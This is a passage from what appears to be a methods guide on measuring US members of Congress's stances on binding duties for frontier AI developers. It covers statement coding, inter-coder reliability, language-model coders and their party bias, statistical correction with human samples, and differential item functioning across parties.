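| Cosponsoring later | Low to join, awkward to leave | Any member, until the Congress ends | Depends on who has already signed and who is lobbying |
| Signing a letter | Very low | Whoever the organiser invites | Reflects recruitment, and signers may have different reasons |
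| Answering a published questionnaire | Moderate: opponents can quote it | Every candidate who receives it | Misses those who decline, and money may influence the rest |
| Answering a group privately | Low | Candidates whose support the group is considering | Leans towards what the group wants to hear |

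## Collecting and coding public statements

Legislators can talk about AI whenever they like, whereas they can cosponsor only bills that have been written and answer only questionnaires they are sent. Statements could therefore provide evidence about almost any legislator, including opponents of regulation, who have had hardly any bills to cosponsor. But members talk a great deal, mostly about other subjects, and a researcher who starts from well-known quotations will find many statements by Josh Hawley and Bernie Sanders and none by most of their colleagues. To treat members equally, the researcher should choose the sources, search terms and coding rules before looking at any individual member.

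### Finding the statements

Floor speeches, press releases, newsletters and official social media accounts are available for nearly every member, so they make a fair starting point. Hearing transcripts are useful mainly for members of the committees that held hearings on AI. Interviews often contain the most revealing remarks because a reporter can press for an answer. But reporters mostly call members who are known for the subject, so it is safer to keep interviews in a separate file and check whether adding them changes the scores.

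A single source can give a misleading picture of a member. *Epistemic orientation predicts legislative effectiveness among members of the US Congress* (Aroyehun, Lewandowsky and Garcia, 2026) measured how far members used the language of evidence rather than intuition in their floor speeches and in their Twitter posts from the same three months. The correlation between the two was 0.44, so one accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. This was a measure of style, and positions may well be more consistent across sources, but a researcher who reads only floor speeches should at least check some members' posts before assuming so.

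The search needs a fixed list of terms, which should be broad. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, a study of how parliaments talk about AI and work, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched 1,514,950 speeches and got 19,411 matches, of which only 5,317 were relevant. They accepted the irrelevant matches because a coder can discard them later but can't recover speeches that the search missed.

Missed statements are hard to detect when the subject is rare. If researchers read 1,000 randomly chosen speeches that a keyword search had not returned and found nothing relevant, up to about 0.3% of all the unreturned speeches could still be relevant, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a collection of about 1.5 million speeches, that would be about 4,500, nearly as many as the search found. A better check is to run a second, independently written list of terms and see what it adds. Researchers should check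 each party separately, since Republicans and Democrats may use different words for the same worry.

Coders now need a separate rule for the phrase "super intelligence." On September 29, 2026, an executive order told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" but didn't change the legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Before then, a politician who used the phrase was probably talking about systems that surpass human abilities, as Sanders was when he planned a bill to ban superintelligence. Since then, the phrase may refer to any AI, including software that sorts tax returns. The order doesn't bind members of Congress, but some will adopt the administration's term, Republicans probably more than Democrats.

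Some members now use "super intelligence" as another name for AI. A search for only "AI" and "artificial intelligence" will miss their statements, and a coder who treats "super intelligence" as a sign of concern will record a worry they never expressed. The search should therefore include both "super intelligence" and "superintelligence", but coders should ignore the term when judging a speaker's position. They should look instead at what the speaker says the system could do, such as outperform people at everything or escape human control.

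### Turning statements into data

Coders should record each statement's date, source, audience and exact words. They should also record whether the member volunteered the remark or was answering a question and, for a bill that has changed as much as the FRONTIER Act, which version the member had in mind. Duplicates can distort a count, so a press release that an office posts on its website and four social media accounts should count only once.

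Long texts then need splitting. Aroyehun and colleagues removed procedural remarks and very short texts, then cut speeches into segments of about 150 tokens (words or pieces of words). That works for measuring style, but a cut at a fixed length can separate "my opponents say" from "we should require testing". A single claim is the better unit for measuring positions, and the coder should be able to see the surrounding paragraph. For example, Speaker Mike Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves. The first claim is about whether catastrophic risk is real and the second is about binding duties, so they belong in different measures.

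The codebook is the set of written rules that tells coders what to do with each claim. It should include the definition of the position, the possible codes and plenty of borderline examples. Here are some invented statements, coded for support of binding duties on frontier developers:

| Statement | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "No company should release a model like this until the government has tested it." | Supports | Names a compulsory duty |
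| "These firms know their own systems, and Washington should leave safety to them." | Opposes | Rejects duties in favour of self-regulation |
| "We need guardrails on AI." | No codable position | Could mean almost anything |
| "Red tape would hand this race to China." | Depends on context | Counts only if the member is discussing frontier duties |
| "Super Intelligence will transform our farms." | Not relevant | Takes no position on the question |

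Two people should then code the same sample without seeing each other's answers or, where possible, the member's name or party. The sample should contain enough statements from each party and some that look difficult, because coders learn little from agreeing about obviously irrelevant speeches. If they disagree a lot, the researcher revises the codebook and tries it on a new sample.

### Cohen's kappa

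Simple percentage agreement can make unreliable coding look good. Suppose two coders each read 100 statements and decide whether each one supports binding duties.

| | Coder B: supports | Coder B: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: supports | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Coder A: does not | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 90 statements. But two people who each put 25% of the statements in the first category at random would also agree fairly often. Both would choose "supports" 6.25% of the time (0.25 × 0.25) and "does not" 56.25% of the time (0.75 × 0.75), for a total of 62.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders got beyond that:

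kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625), or about 0.73. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Now suppose support is much rarer. The coders agree that 2 statements support duties and 88 do not, and they disagree about the other 10, with each coder marking five of them as supportive. They still agree 90% of the time, but chance agreement is now about 87% and kappa is only 0.23. Of the 12 statements that at least one coder marks as supportive, they agree on only two. Calls for duties on frontier developers are rare in members' statements about AI, so 90% agreement on them would mean very little without kappa.

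Kappa measures reliability, not validity, so two coders could reach 0.95 with a codebook that measures the wrong thing.

### Recording silence

A search will find nothing relevant for many members. It matters why, so a blank cell in a spreadsheet isn't enough.

| What happened | What to record |
|---|---|
| Nobody has searched the member's sources, or they are incomplete | Not searched |
| A full search found no mention of AI | Silent on AI, with the number of texts searched |
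| The member discusses AI but never duties on frontier developers | Silent on this question, with the number of AI statements |
| The member raises the question but takes no side | No codable position |
| The member declined to answer a direct question | Declined, with the date and who asked |

None of these entries gives the member a score, but the numbers help with interpretation. By early 2026, about 1.7% of the speeches that Chueri and Törnberg collected matched their AI search terms. At that rate, a member who made 60 speeches on random subjects would have about a 36% chance of never mentioning AI, so their silence would be unremarkable. Chance would be a much less likely explanation for silence across 2,000 speeches.

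Even a complete search may reveal little about how a silent member would vote. Suppose half of the members would vote for mandatory testing, and that 30% of these supporters and 5% of the opponents have publicly called for it. A member who has never called for it still has a 42% chance of voting yes, compared with 50% before the search. Coding that member as an opponent would treat weak evidence of opposition as conclusive.

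### AI and work in 33 parliaments

Once people can apply the codebook reliably, a language model can code the remaining texts. Trackers of Congress already do something like this, but Chueri and Törnberg document their work more fully. They collected speeches given from January 2023 to April 2026, mainly on the floor of lower houses, in countries including the United States, Britain, India, Brazil and Japan. The US part covers the House, so it excludes Hawley's and Blumenthal's Senate speeches.

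After the dictionary search, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro classified each of the 19,411 matches, in the original language, by whether it connected AI with work. For relevant speeches, it recorded whether the speaker presented AI as a threat or an opportunity, and which of four responses the speaker favoured: regulation and restriction, support for adoption and investment, training, or compensation for workers. A speech could get more than one label. The model was also required to extract the passage that justified its classification. The researchers had derived the categories from theory, and human coders refined the rules on difficult cases. The prompt didn't include the speaker's party family or the researchers' expectations.

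The researchers checked the model against 728 human-coded observations. The lead coder had labelled 538 of these, which formed the main benchmark. The model agreed with this coder on 97.8% of judgements about whether a speech was relevant, with a kappa of 0.947. A second coder labelled the other 190, which the researchers had deliberately filled with borderline cases, earlier disagreements and rare categories. Agreement fell to 85.8% and kappa to 0.679.

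Both kappas measure agreement on whether a speech was relevant, which is easier to judge than the speaker's position. For the threat, opportunity and response labels, the paper reports F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the human's labels that the model found. The scores were 0.893 for threat or opportunity and 0.878 for response on the main benchmark, and 0.891 and 0.828 on the hard cases. These are good results, but they cover only speeches that the model and the human had both judged relevant, so they leave out mistakes in judging relevance. Each kappa also compares the model with only one person, so it can't show whether two people would have agreed.

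Adoption and investment made up 55.2% of the responses that speakers mentioned, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation for workers who lose out only 2.3%. Research on automation had led political scientists to expect more arguments about compensation. The share of AI speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0% in 2023 to 33.8% in early 2026, though such speeches were still well below 1% of all parliamentary speech.

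Parties talked about AI and work to a similar extent but took very different positions. Among speeches with a clear diagnosis, about nine in ten from the radical left presented AI as a threat to work, while 80% to 86% of those from conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical right parties presented it as an opportunity. The radical right's position is surprising because earlier research had found that workers exposed to automation were more likely to vote for radical right parties. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally often, and greens split evenly between regulation and adoption.

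The researchers had asked the model to code for issues related to work. The largest topic in the regulation category, at 36.1%, was protection for copyright, creative work and the media, and safeguards against job losses made up another 27.2%. A researcher studying frontier AI risk who counted all "speeches in favour of regulating AI" as support for AI safety would mostly have been counting concern for musicians, journalists and other workers.

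### Asking a model to compare senators

Some researchers collect no statements and instead ask a language model to compare politicians, relying on its training data. Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, gave ChatGPT-3.5 the names, parties and states of two senators and asked which was more likely to support gun control. They asked three times about each of the 5,151 possible pairs among the 102 senators they studied from the 2019–21 Congress, and did the same for abortion and general ideology.

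They turned the answers into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which works much like chess ratings. Each senator i has a score λᵢ (lambda), and the scores are related to the comparisons by:

log[P(i beats j) ÷ P(j beats i)] = λᵢ − λⱼ

"Beats" means the model picks senator i as the stronger supporter. Two senators with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring senator a 73% chance and a lead of 2 gives 88%. A computer finds the scores that best fit all the comparisons, so a senator gains more from beating a strong supporter of gun control than from beating a known opponent of it.

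The scores were plausible and captured more than a left-right ranking. Sanders scored as the most liberal senator overall but in the middle of the Democrats on guns, consistent with his often cautious position on the issue as a senator from a state with a hunting tradition. Pat Toomey, who had backed background checks, was the Republican most favourable to gun control. On abortion, Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski, two Republicans who call themselves pro-choice, scored among the Democrats. The gun scores explained about 21% of the variation in Republicans' grades from the National Rifle Association, while DW-NOMINATE explained almost none. Within each party, the abortion scores also predicted an abortion rights group's grades better than DW-NOMINATE did.

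ChatGPT may have seen the gun and abortion grades in its training data, so the most interesting test used a vote held after that data ended in September 2021. In June 2022, the Senate passed a gun safety law with the support of 15 Republicans. Among 45 Republican senators, the gun scores helped predict who voted yes even after the researchers controlled for DW-NOMINATE. An increase of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 gun scale multiplied the odds of a yes vote by about 8.6, but this estimate was imprecise, and the data were consistent with a multiplier anywhere from less than 2 to more than 40.

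The method is attractive for AI because it needs no votes and gives every senator a score. But a model's answers reflect senators' reputations. On guns and abortion, decades of votes, speeches, news stories and interest-group grades had given nearly every senator a reputation before anyone asked ChatGPT. Hawley and Blumenthal have reputations on frontier AI, but many of their colleagues have said little about it. If someone asks a model which of two Republicans who have said nothing about AI is more supportive of compulsory testing, it will probably choose based on their general image, and its answer will look as definite as one based on evidence.

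Repeating the questions wouldn't expose the problem. The gun scores from repeated runs correlated with each other at 0.993 or higher, but a model that guessed from the same stereotype every time would be equally consistent. Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, defends the use of model memory in narrower cases, where there is a good theoretical reason to care about the thing being measured and an expert survey is impossible now but would have been possible earlier. Wu used the method to recover how people had seen federal agencies before the mass layoffs of 2025, and the scores from three models correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with a 2014 survey of federal executives. Wu also warns that models may misjudge subjects that appear rarely in their training data, that their uncertainty is hard to measure, and that there may be nothing to check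 the scores against when the concept is new. All three warnings apply to senators' positions on frontier AI.

### Comparing texts and scoring them

A researcher can avoid relying on the model's memory of legislators by having it compare statements instead of names. In *Concept-Guided Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Pairwise Comparison Scoring of Texts* (2023), Wu, Tucker and colleagues did this with tweets that expressed dislike of a political party. The model first answered a fixed series of questions about each tweet, including which party it was about and whether it expressed dislike of that party, and then compared the tweets with these answers attached. The researchers used 200 hand-labelled tweets to develop the questions. When they converted the scores from these comparisons into yes-or-no labels, the results nearly matched or exceeded those of a smaller model trained on 3,000 labelled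 tweets. For AI policy, the questions might be whether a statement mentions a duty on developers, whether the duty would be compulsory, and what harm it is meant to prevent.

Asking a language model to compare every pair of statements takes many requests. A set of 1,000 statements makes 499,500 pairs, although a researcher can use a sample of them. Asking the model to score each statement from 1 to 9 takes far fewer requests. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on survey answers about immigration, campaign advertisements, and remarks by House members in committee hearings. People had already compared thousands of pairs of these texts, so there was a human ranking to check the results against.

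When asked to name a score, models clustered their answers around a few numbers. One gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. Pairwise comparison did better, but averaging all nine possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, worked as well or better and took less computation. If a model gives 6 a probability of 60%, 7 a probability of 30% and 8 a probability of 10%, the weighted score is 6.5 instead of 6. Showing the model five scored examples usually helped too. Small models trained on 1,000 to 2,000 pairs compared by humans often matched or beat much larger models that had only received instructions.

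The best instructed models had rank correlations of about 0.9 with the human scores for advertisements, but only 0.66 for grandstanding (taking positions or attacking opponents instead of seeking information) in House hearings. The hearings task was the closest to coding legislators' statements. A model could also put texts in nearly the right order but get the distances between them badly wrong, much as interest-group scorecards do with legislators.

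These tests used models that are now several generations old. Newer models are better at following a long codebook and finding the passage that supports a label. Chueri and Törnberg got their results without giving the model any training examples. But the weighting remedy may be harder to use now, because companies with closed models reveal few or none of the probabilities. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the probability of at least one of the nine scores was missing for more than 90% of texts. Licht and colleagues also cite evidence that having a model reason before it answers can distort the probabilities, and most of the strongest models now reason by default.

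A scale of concrete policies like Broockman's can measure support for binding duties without the 1-to-9 scores, and readers can check the model's choice against the text. Pairwise comparison is then useful for statements in the same category that differ in strength. Averaging across several models may also help. Benoit (2025) reports that averaged model estimates of party positions on six issues correlated highly with ratings by country specialists. Those were mostly familiar issues for established parties, so the result may not hold for individual legislators' positions on AI.

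### How party labels sway model coders

Human coders read the same sentence differently when they know who said it. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, tested whether language models do the same. They had four models classify 200 statements from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral about immigration. Each model classified every statement in five versions, one with no party named and four that attributed it to different parties.

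Attributing a statement to the Greens made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to call it positive. Attributing it to the far-right Freedom Party made them 17.2 points more likely to call it negative. In an earlier experiment with the same statements, human coders also reacted to those two labels but not to the names of the centre-left and centre-right parties, whereas the models reacted to those names too. Telling the models to ignore the party didn't remove the effect.

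Knowing the speaker's party may help a coder correctly interpret an ambiguous statement, such as "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." But if the purpose is to find out whether Republicans and Democrats differ on AI, a coder who uses party to interpret unclear statements has partly assumed the answer.

When Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the test with statements on less divisive subjects, they found no systematic differences between party labels. This is reassuring for coding statements about frontier AI in 2026, since neither party has a settled position on it. But if the parties become known for opposite positions, newer models will learn to associate each party with its position, and their coding could then exaggerate how far the parties have moved apart.

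Removing names and parties from the text is the simplest precaution, though a model may still recognise a famous speaker or a party's slogans. The researcher can also run the Austrian experiment on a few hundred AI statements, swapping "Republican" and "Democrat" and counting how many codes change. It isn't safe to assume the direction of the bias and adjust for it. *Two Wrongs, No Right*, a 2026 audit of three small open models, found that their errors in labelling political and harmful content weren't all in the same direction, and that one model systematically avoided labelling content as harmful.

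### Correcting a model with a random human sample

Even a fairly accurate model can badly distort a comparison between groups. Suppose a model codes 1,000 Republican and 1,000 Democratic statements, and classifies 30% of the Republican ones and 60% of the Democratic ones as supporting binding duties. People then code a random 100 from each party. In the Republican sample, the model missed ten supportive statements and wrongly counted two others as supportive, so its count was eight too low. In the Democratic sample, it missed two and wrongly counted eight, so its count was six too high. Correcting for these errors changes the estimates to 38% and 54%. The model coded about 90% of the sampled statements correctly, but its results showed a gap between the parties of 30 points instead of 16.

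Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a general version of this correction, called design-based supervised learning. It replaces each text's label with:

corrected label = g + (R ÷ π) × (Y − g)

- g is the predicted label, based on the language model's answer and any other useful information about the text.
- Y is the human coder's label.
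- R is 1 if a person coded the text and 0 otherwise.
- π (pi) is the probability that the researcher would select the text for human coding.

If nobody coded the text, the corrected label is the model's prediction. If somebody did, the formula adds the prediction's error (the human label minus the prediction), scaled up to account for similar errors in texts that nobody checked. For example, if one text in ten is selected for human coding, each error is multiplied by ten. The correction works even when the model is badly biased, as long as the researcher chose the sample at random with known probabilities and the human labels are right. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) extends the approach to human labels that contain errors.

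In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, a model with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. In a real set of 500 texts about misinformation, the model was right 78% of the time, but its estimate of how common misinformation was had an average error of nine percentage points. With 100 human labels, the correction removed nearly all of that bias. Corrected estimates are still uncertain, however. In the example of the two parties, the corrected gap of 16 points has a margin of error of about nine points.

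The method corrects averages and relationships, so it suits a study of how the parties differ or how Congress has changed. It can't correct an individual member's rating. If the model predicts a 1 for a statement that a person codes as 0, and the researcher selected one text in ten for hand coding, the corrected label is −9. That number is meaningful only as part of an average, so it can't describe what one senator said. Anyone who publishes ratings of named legislators should have a person read every statement that counts towards them. This is quite feasible because most members have said very little about duties on frontier developers.

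### Whether talk predicts votes

A senator can publicly call for tough rules and then vote against them days later. This kind of mismatch matters less for measuring stance than for forecasting votes.

There is little evidence on how well statements predict votes, and much of it is indirect. Wu and colleagues' study of a gun vote shows that a senator's reputation on one issue can help predict a later vote even when general ideology is already known. But the study took each senator's reputation from ChatGPT, which would have drawn on past votes and press coverage as well as statements, so it can't show how well statements alone would have predicted the vote. The test was also informative only for Republicans, because every Democrat voted yes. Statements can improve a forecast most where a party is divided, and frontier AI may divide both parties.

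If statements work like the cosponsorships that Kirkland and Harden studied, the least reliable statements on AI will come from members whose party leaders and constituents disagree, such as a Republican whose voters want AI companies regulated but whose leaders don't.

Being in power may also affect what parties say about AI. Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were somewhat more favourable to AI adoption than opposition parties, after allowing for party family, country and year. They can't tell whether parties become more favourable when they take office. But some Democrats who called for strict rules in the minority may be more cautious once they control Congress and have to write the bill.

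How well a statement predicts a member's vote also depends on what the member said. In the earlier example, 30% of future supporters and 5% of future opponents had publicly called for mandatory testing, and a member who had done so would have an 86% chance of voting for it. If 80% of future supporters and 50% of future opponents had called for "guardrails", a member who used that word would have only a 62% chance of voting yes, compared with 50% for a member about whom nothing was known. These percentages are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones for Congress until it votes on a frontier bill.

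## Combining the evidence and comparing members across parties

For a typical senator, a researcher might have one useful vote, a record of which bills the senator signed on to, and a few coded statements. An ideal-point model can use all of them, because the equation that relates a member's position to a vote works for any act that a member either performs or doesn't. Each item has its own difficulty and discrimination, as each vote does.

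### One model for votes, signatures and statements

A simple version has low, middle and high levels of support for binding duties on frontier developers. The researcher starts by treating each level as equally likely, then updates the probabilities after each act, as in the earlier example of a contested vote, where members at the three levels voted yes 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. Suppose that members at these levels also have a 1%, 5% and 20% chance of cosponsoring a particular frontier bill, and a 5%, 15% and 40% chance of publicly calling for mandatory testing. These percentages are invented.

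| The senator's record | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted yes | 13% | 33% | 53% |
| Voted yes and cosponsored | 1% | 13% | 86% |
| Voted yes, didn't cosponsor | 15% | 36% | 49% |
| Voted yes, didn't cosponsor, called for mandatory testing | 3% | 21% | 76% |
| Voted yes, didn't cosponsor, and a full search found no such call | 19% | 41% | 39% |

The signature changes the estimate a lot, but its absence changes it little, because four in five strong supporters don't sign. A senator's silence counts as evidence only if someone has searched the senator's statements properly, and otherwise the researcher should leave that item out.

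A scorecard that gives one point for each act would hide these differences. Suppose Senator A voted yes on three near-unanimous bills and signed nothing, while Senator B missed two of those votes, voted yes on the third and cosponsored the frontier bill. The scorecard would rank A above B, by three points to two. But if 98% of low-support members and 99.5% of high-support members vote yes on near-unanimous bills, A's record makes high support slightly less likely than low support, at about 0.85 to 1, while B's makes high support about 20 times as likely as low support.

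Adding up points can work if the points reflect how informative each act is. To distinguish high from low support, an act's points should be the logarithm of how many times more likely a member with high support is to do it than a member with low support. A signature is then worth 3.0 points, a yes on the contested bill 1.4, a near-unanimous yes 0.015, and leaving a bill unsigned −0.2.

With so few votes, the data can't establish the assumed probabilities precisely, so they are somewhat arbitrary, as scorecard points are. But readers can dispute the claim that one strong supporter in five signs a given bill and rerun the calculation with one in ten, while a scorecard contains no comparable claim to check.

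Another difficulty is that there can be hundreds of statements for each vote. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* warns that simply pooling sources in one model gives biased estimates when the sources contain different amounts of information. The paper's method starts with positions estimated separately from each source, measures the distance between each pair of candidates in each source, and finds the positions that best preserve those distances. It weights every source equally, which is sensible for long voting records and large sets of campaign donations, but on AI it would let one or two votes count as much as three years of speeches. A simpler precaution is to reduce each member's statements on a question to one item per period.

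The three-level model also assumes that every kind of act by a member reflects the same stance. *Explaining Differences in Voting Patterns Across Voting Domains Using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2023) relaxes a similar assumption for procedural votes and votes on final passage. It gives each legislator a position for each kind of vote and estimates the probability that the two positions are the same. Legislators whose positions match, known as bridges, connect the two scales. Congress has held too few votes on AI to fit such a model, but a researcher can at least list the members whose statements and votes conflict before averaging the two.

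### When two acts are really one

Multiplying the chances is correct only if performing one act doesn't make another more or less likely among members with the same stance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) call this local independence in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, and most models of this kind assume it.

Updating the odds separately for each act assumes that the acts are independent once the legislator's level of support is known, but they often aren't. An office that cosponsors a testing bill and puts out a press release calling for the same tests has made one decision. If the odds of high against low support are 4 to 1 after a yes vote, and the cosponsorship raises them to 80 to 1, counting the press release as separate evidence would raise them to 640 to 1. The researcher should instead count the cosponsorship and press release as one item.

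A senator's missing cosponsorships can also share a cause. Some senators may not cosponsor any bill until a committee takes it up, so ten missing cosponsorships could reflect that habit rather than ten separate decisions to withhold support.

### Differential item functioning

Members of different parties may also differ in how likely they are to perform an act, even when they hold the same position. Researchers call this problem differential item functioning and have studied it most in educational and psychological tests. A maths question about cricket, for example, may be harder for pupils who have never seen the game than for equally able pupils who have. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, stress that a difference in how often two groups give an answer isn't enough to show this problem. If Republicans sign fewer testing bills only because fewer of them want testing,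 the gap reflects a real difference in position. The problem arises when a Republican and a Democrat who want testing equally have different chances of signing, perhaps because the sponsor asked only Democrats.

Suppose a Republican senator voted yes on the contested bill, so the odds are 4 to 1 that the senator's support is high rather than low. The senator has signed none of the ten frontier bills that Democrats have led. Democrats at the three levels of support, from low to high, sign each bill 1%, 5% and 20% of the time. Republicans at the same levels sign a fifth as often, or 0.2%, 1% and 4% of the time.

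| Rates used for the ten unsigned bills | Low | Middle | High | Odds of high against low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans' own rates | 17% | 38% | 45% | 2.7 to 1 |
| Democrats' rates | 32% | 53% | 15% | 0.5 to 1 |

With the correct rates, each unsigned bill multiplies the odds by 0.96 ÷ 0.998, so ten multiply them by about 0.68. With the Democrats' rates, each one multiplies the odds by 0.80 ÷ 0.99, so ten multiply them by about 0.12. A researcher who used the Democrats' rates would conclude that a senator who probably supports binding duties is twice as likely to have low support as high, even though the record contains no act of opposition.

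The mistake affects only the bills a member hasn't signed. If the senator had signed one of the bills, the signature would be 20 times as likely from a strong supporter as from a weak one in either party, since 4% is 20 times 0.2%. But most members haven't signed most AI bills, so the mistake would affect most of the data.

### How the parties talk about AI

Statements can have the same problem, because Republicans and Democrats often discuss AI in different terms. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* found many Republicans eager to keep pace with China. Representative Andy Barr of Kentucky called AI "an economic competitiveness issue, a national security issue, and a China issue." Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, talked about concentrated wealth, the cost of data centres and chatbots that say dangerous things to children. Axios' *Inside Democrats' emerging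 AI playbook* (2025) described a Democratic message about economic divides and harm to workers.

Discrimination divides the parties more sharply. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied state laws on AI. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required proof that software used to help decide who stays in jail before trial was free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem. The Republican sponsor dropped the requirement and focused on opening the "black box", and the bill passed unanimously. In Colorado two years later, a bill on insurers' use of AI turned into a debate about racial discrimination and passed on a party-line vote. The bills imposed different duties, so their wording can't fully explain the difference in the votes. But a coder who looked for concern about AI mainly in the language of fairness would find less of it among Republicans.

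Legislators can also use the same phrase to support different policies. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) quotes Brett Guthrie, a Republican committee chairman, saying that the country "is in an AI arms race with China" while considering a bill to waive environmental rules for mineral refineries. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, used the same race to argue for restricting chip sales. Talk of winning the race might therefore indicate opposition to duties among Republicans but reveal nothing about Democrats' views on them. Wallin and Huang call this non-uniform differential item functioning, meaning that groups differ both in how common the item is and in how strongly it is connected to the stance. Adding the same correction to every Republican's score can't fix the difference in the strength of that connection.

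Many members don't fit the pattern. At a June 2025 hearing (U.S. Congress, 2025), Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* of an AI army that had escaped human control, then warned that China was trying to dominate artificial general intelligence. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a hearing about beating China at which Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, asked about the risks of automated AI research and Ro Khanna, a Democrat, raised outside verification of safety standards. Both were asking about frontier AI, but a keyword list built from either man's questions could have missed the other's.

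The pattern may also change. In August 2025, the researcher Heonuk Ha reported on a podcast (Grossmann, *Making AI policy*) that Democrats were more active and more positive than Republicans in promoting AI through legislation. In mid-2026, NOTUS found Democrats much more critical than Republicans. Ha studied bills and NOTUS relied partly on statements, so the parties may not have switched positions. Still, a correction estimated from 2025 data might be wrong for 2027.

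Coders can avoid some of this by recording the duty a member supports separately from the reason the member gives. Here are two invented statements:

- "Nobody should release a model that Beijing could use to build a bioweapon until the government has tested it."
- "No billionaire should release a model that could help someone build a bioweapon until the government has tested it."

Both support compulsory testing to prevent catastrophic misuse, so they get the same code. Hiding names and parties from coders also helps, for the reasons the Austrian experiment on party labels showed. But the words "Beijing" and "billionaire" may still suggest a party, so the codebook should include examples in each party's usual vocabulary.

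### Telling a harder act from a weaker stance

A model can also correct for party differences directly. Chen and colleagues use an equation that, with parties as the groups, becomes:

log odds of acting = a·θ + d + γ·R

- θ (theta) is the member's stance.
- a is the item's discrimination.
- d is how easy the act is for a Democrat.
- R is 1 for Republicans and 0 for Democrats.
- γ (gamma) is the party term for that item. It is negative if the act is harder for Republicans than for Democrats with the same stance, and zero if party makes no difference.

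A fifth of the signing rate in the earlier example corresponds to a γ of roughly −1.7.

The data alone can't determine the party terms. If every a is 1, adding 0.8 to every Republican's stance and subtracting 0.8 from every γ leaves all the predictions unchanged. So if Republicans sign every bill at a lower rate, the model fits equally well whether the reason is weaker support or bills that are harder for Republicans to sign.

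The usual solution is an anchor, an item for which the researcher assumes that γ is zero. In an example from Wallin and Huang, five items have true group terms of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher wrongly uses the last one as the anchor, the second group's estimated average rises by 0.8 and the three fair items appear biased against it, yet the model fits the data exactly as well. In Congress, one badly chosen anchor could make Republicans look much more supportive of regulation than they are.

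Comparisons within a party don't have this problem as long as the party term is the same for all its members. A researcher can therefore rank Republicans against each other without an anchor, which is enough for many purposes. For example, a donor choosing between two candidates in a Republican primary doesn't need to know how either compares with a Democrat.

Some pairs of items can reveal a problem with comparing members across parties, even without an anchor. For example, Democrats might sign bill A more often than bill B, while Republicans sign B more often than A. If signing depends on stance to the same degree for both bills, a difference in the parties' overall positions can't explain the reversal. At least one bill must then work differently in the two parties, though the reversal doesn't show which.

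Including bills led by each party reduces the problem. Suppose each party leads five of the ten bills, and members at every level sign the other party's bills at a fifth of the rate at which they sign their own party's. Missing signatures then count equally against members of both parties, and a senator from either party who voted yes on the contested bill and signed none of the ten would have odds of about 1.1 to 1. But the two sets of bills need to be about equally strict, and Schiff's licensing bill, for example, goes further than Hawley's testing bill.

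### Could the correction erase a real difference?

With enough party terms, a model can explain away any gap between the parties. If Republicans really are less willing to regulate frontier developers, a researcher who attributes all their missing signatures to recruitment and partisanship will wrongly report that the parties agree. This is a serious objection, because some of the gap probably is real. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislative offices in late 2021 and early 2022. Formal government regulation of AI was the preference of 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans. Everyone got the same question, so unequal chances to sign a bill can't explain the difference. (Only about 2% of the offices they contacted took part, so the exact figures may not hold for legislators in general.)

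In the same survey, about 45% of legislators supported requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, with no significant difference between the parties. Using this item as an anchor would be risky, because equal support from both parties doesn't make an item fair. If Republicans are less supportive of duties overall, an item with equal support must be easier for a Republican to endorse than for a Democrat with the same general stance. Anchoring on it would then force the parties' averages together, as expected under the objection.

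The researcher should instead choose anchors for their content and circumstances, before looking at how the parties responded. A published answer to a question that every candidate was asked in the same words is a reasonable choice. So is a committee vote on a narrow amendment that neither party's leaders cared about, if one can be found. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) warns that when there are only a few anchors, results can depend on which items the researcher picks. It is therefore worth repeating the analysis with each anchor left out in turn.

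Some methods don't need named anchors but make another assumption. Among the solutions that fit the data equally well, Chen and colleagues choose the one with the smallest sum of absolute party terms. This finds the right answer if all the items have the same discrimination and more than half have no party term. It can fail badly for AI bills. Suppose Democrats led three of five bills, those three each had a true γ of −1.7, and the other two were fair. The method would treat the three Democratic bills as fair, lower Republicans' average stance by 1.7, and make the two fair bills appear to favour Republicans.

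No statistical method can show whether a measured gap between the parties is real without an assumption from outside the data. A researcher can publish the gap as estimated with no party terms, with the preferred anchors, and with other plausible anchors. If Republicans score lower every time, the difference is probably real. If the gap disappears when one questionable anchor changes, the researcher should say that the size of the party difference is unknown.

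### Anchoring vignettes

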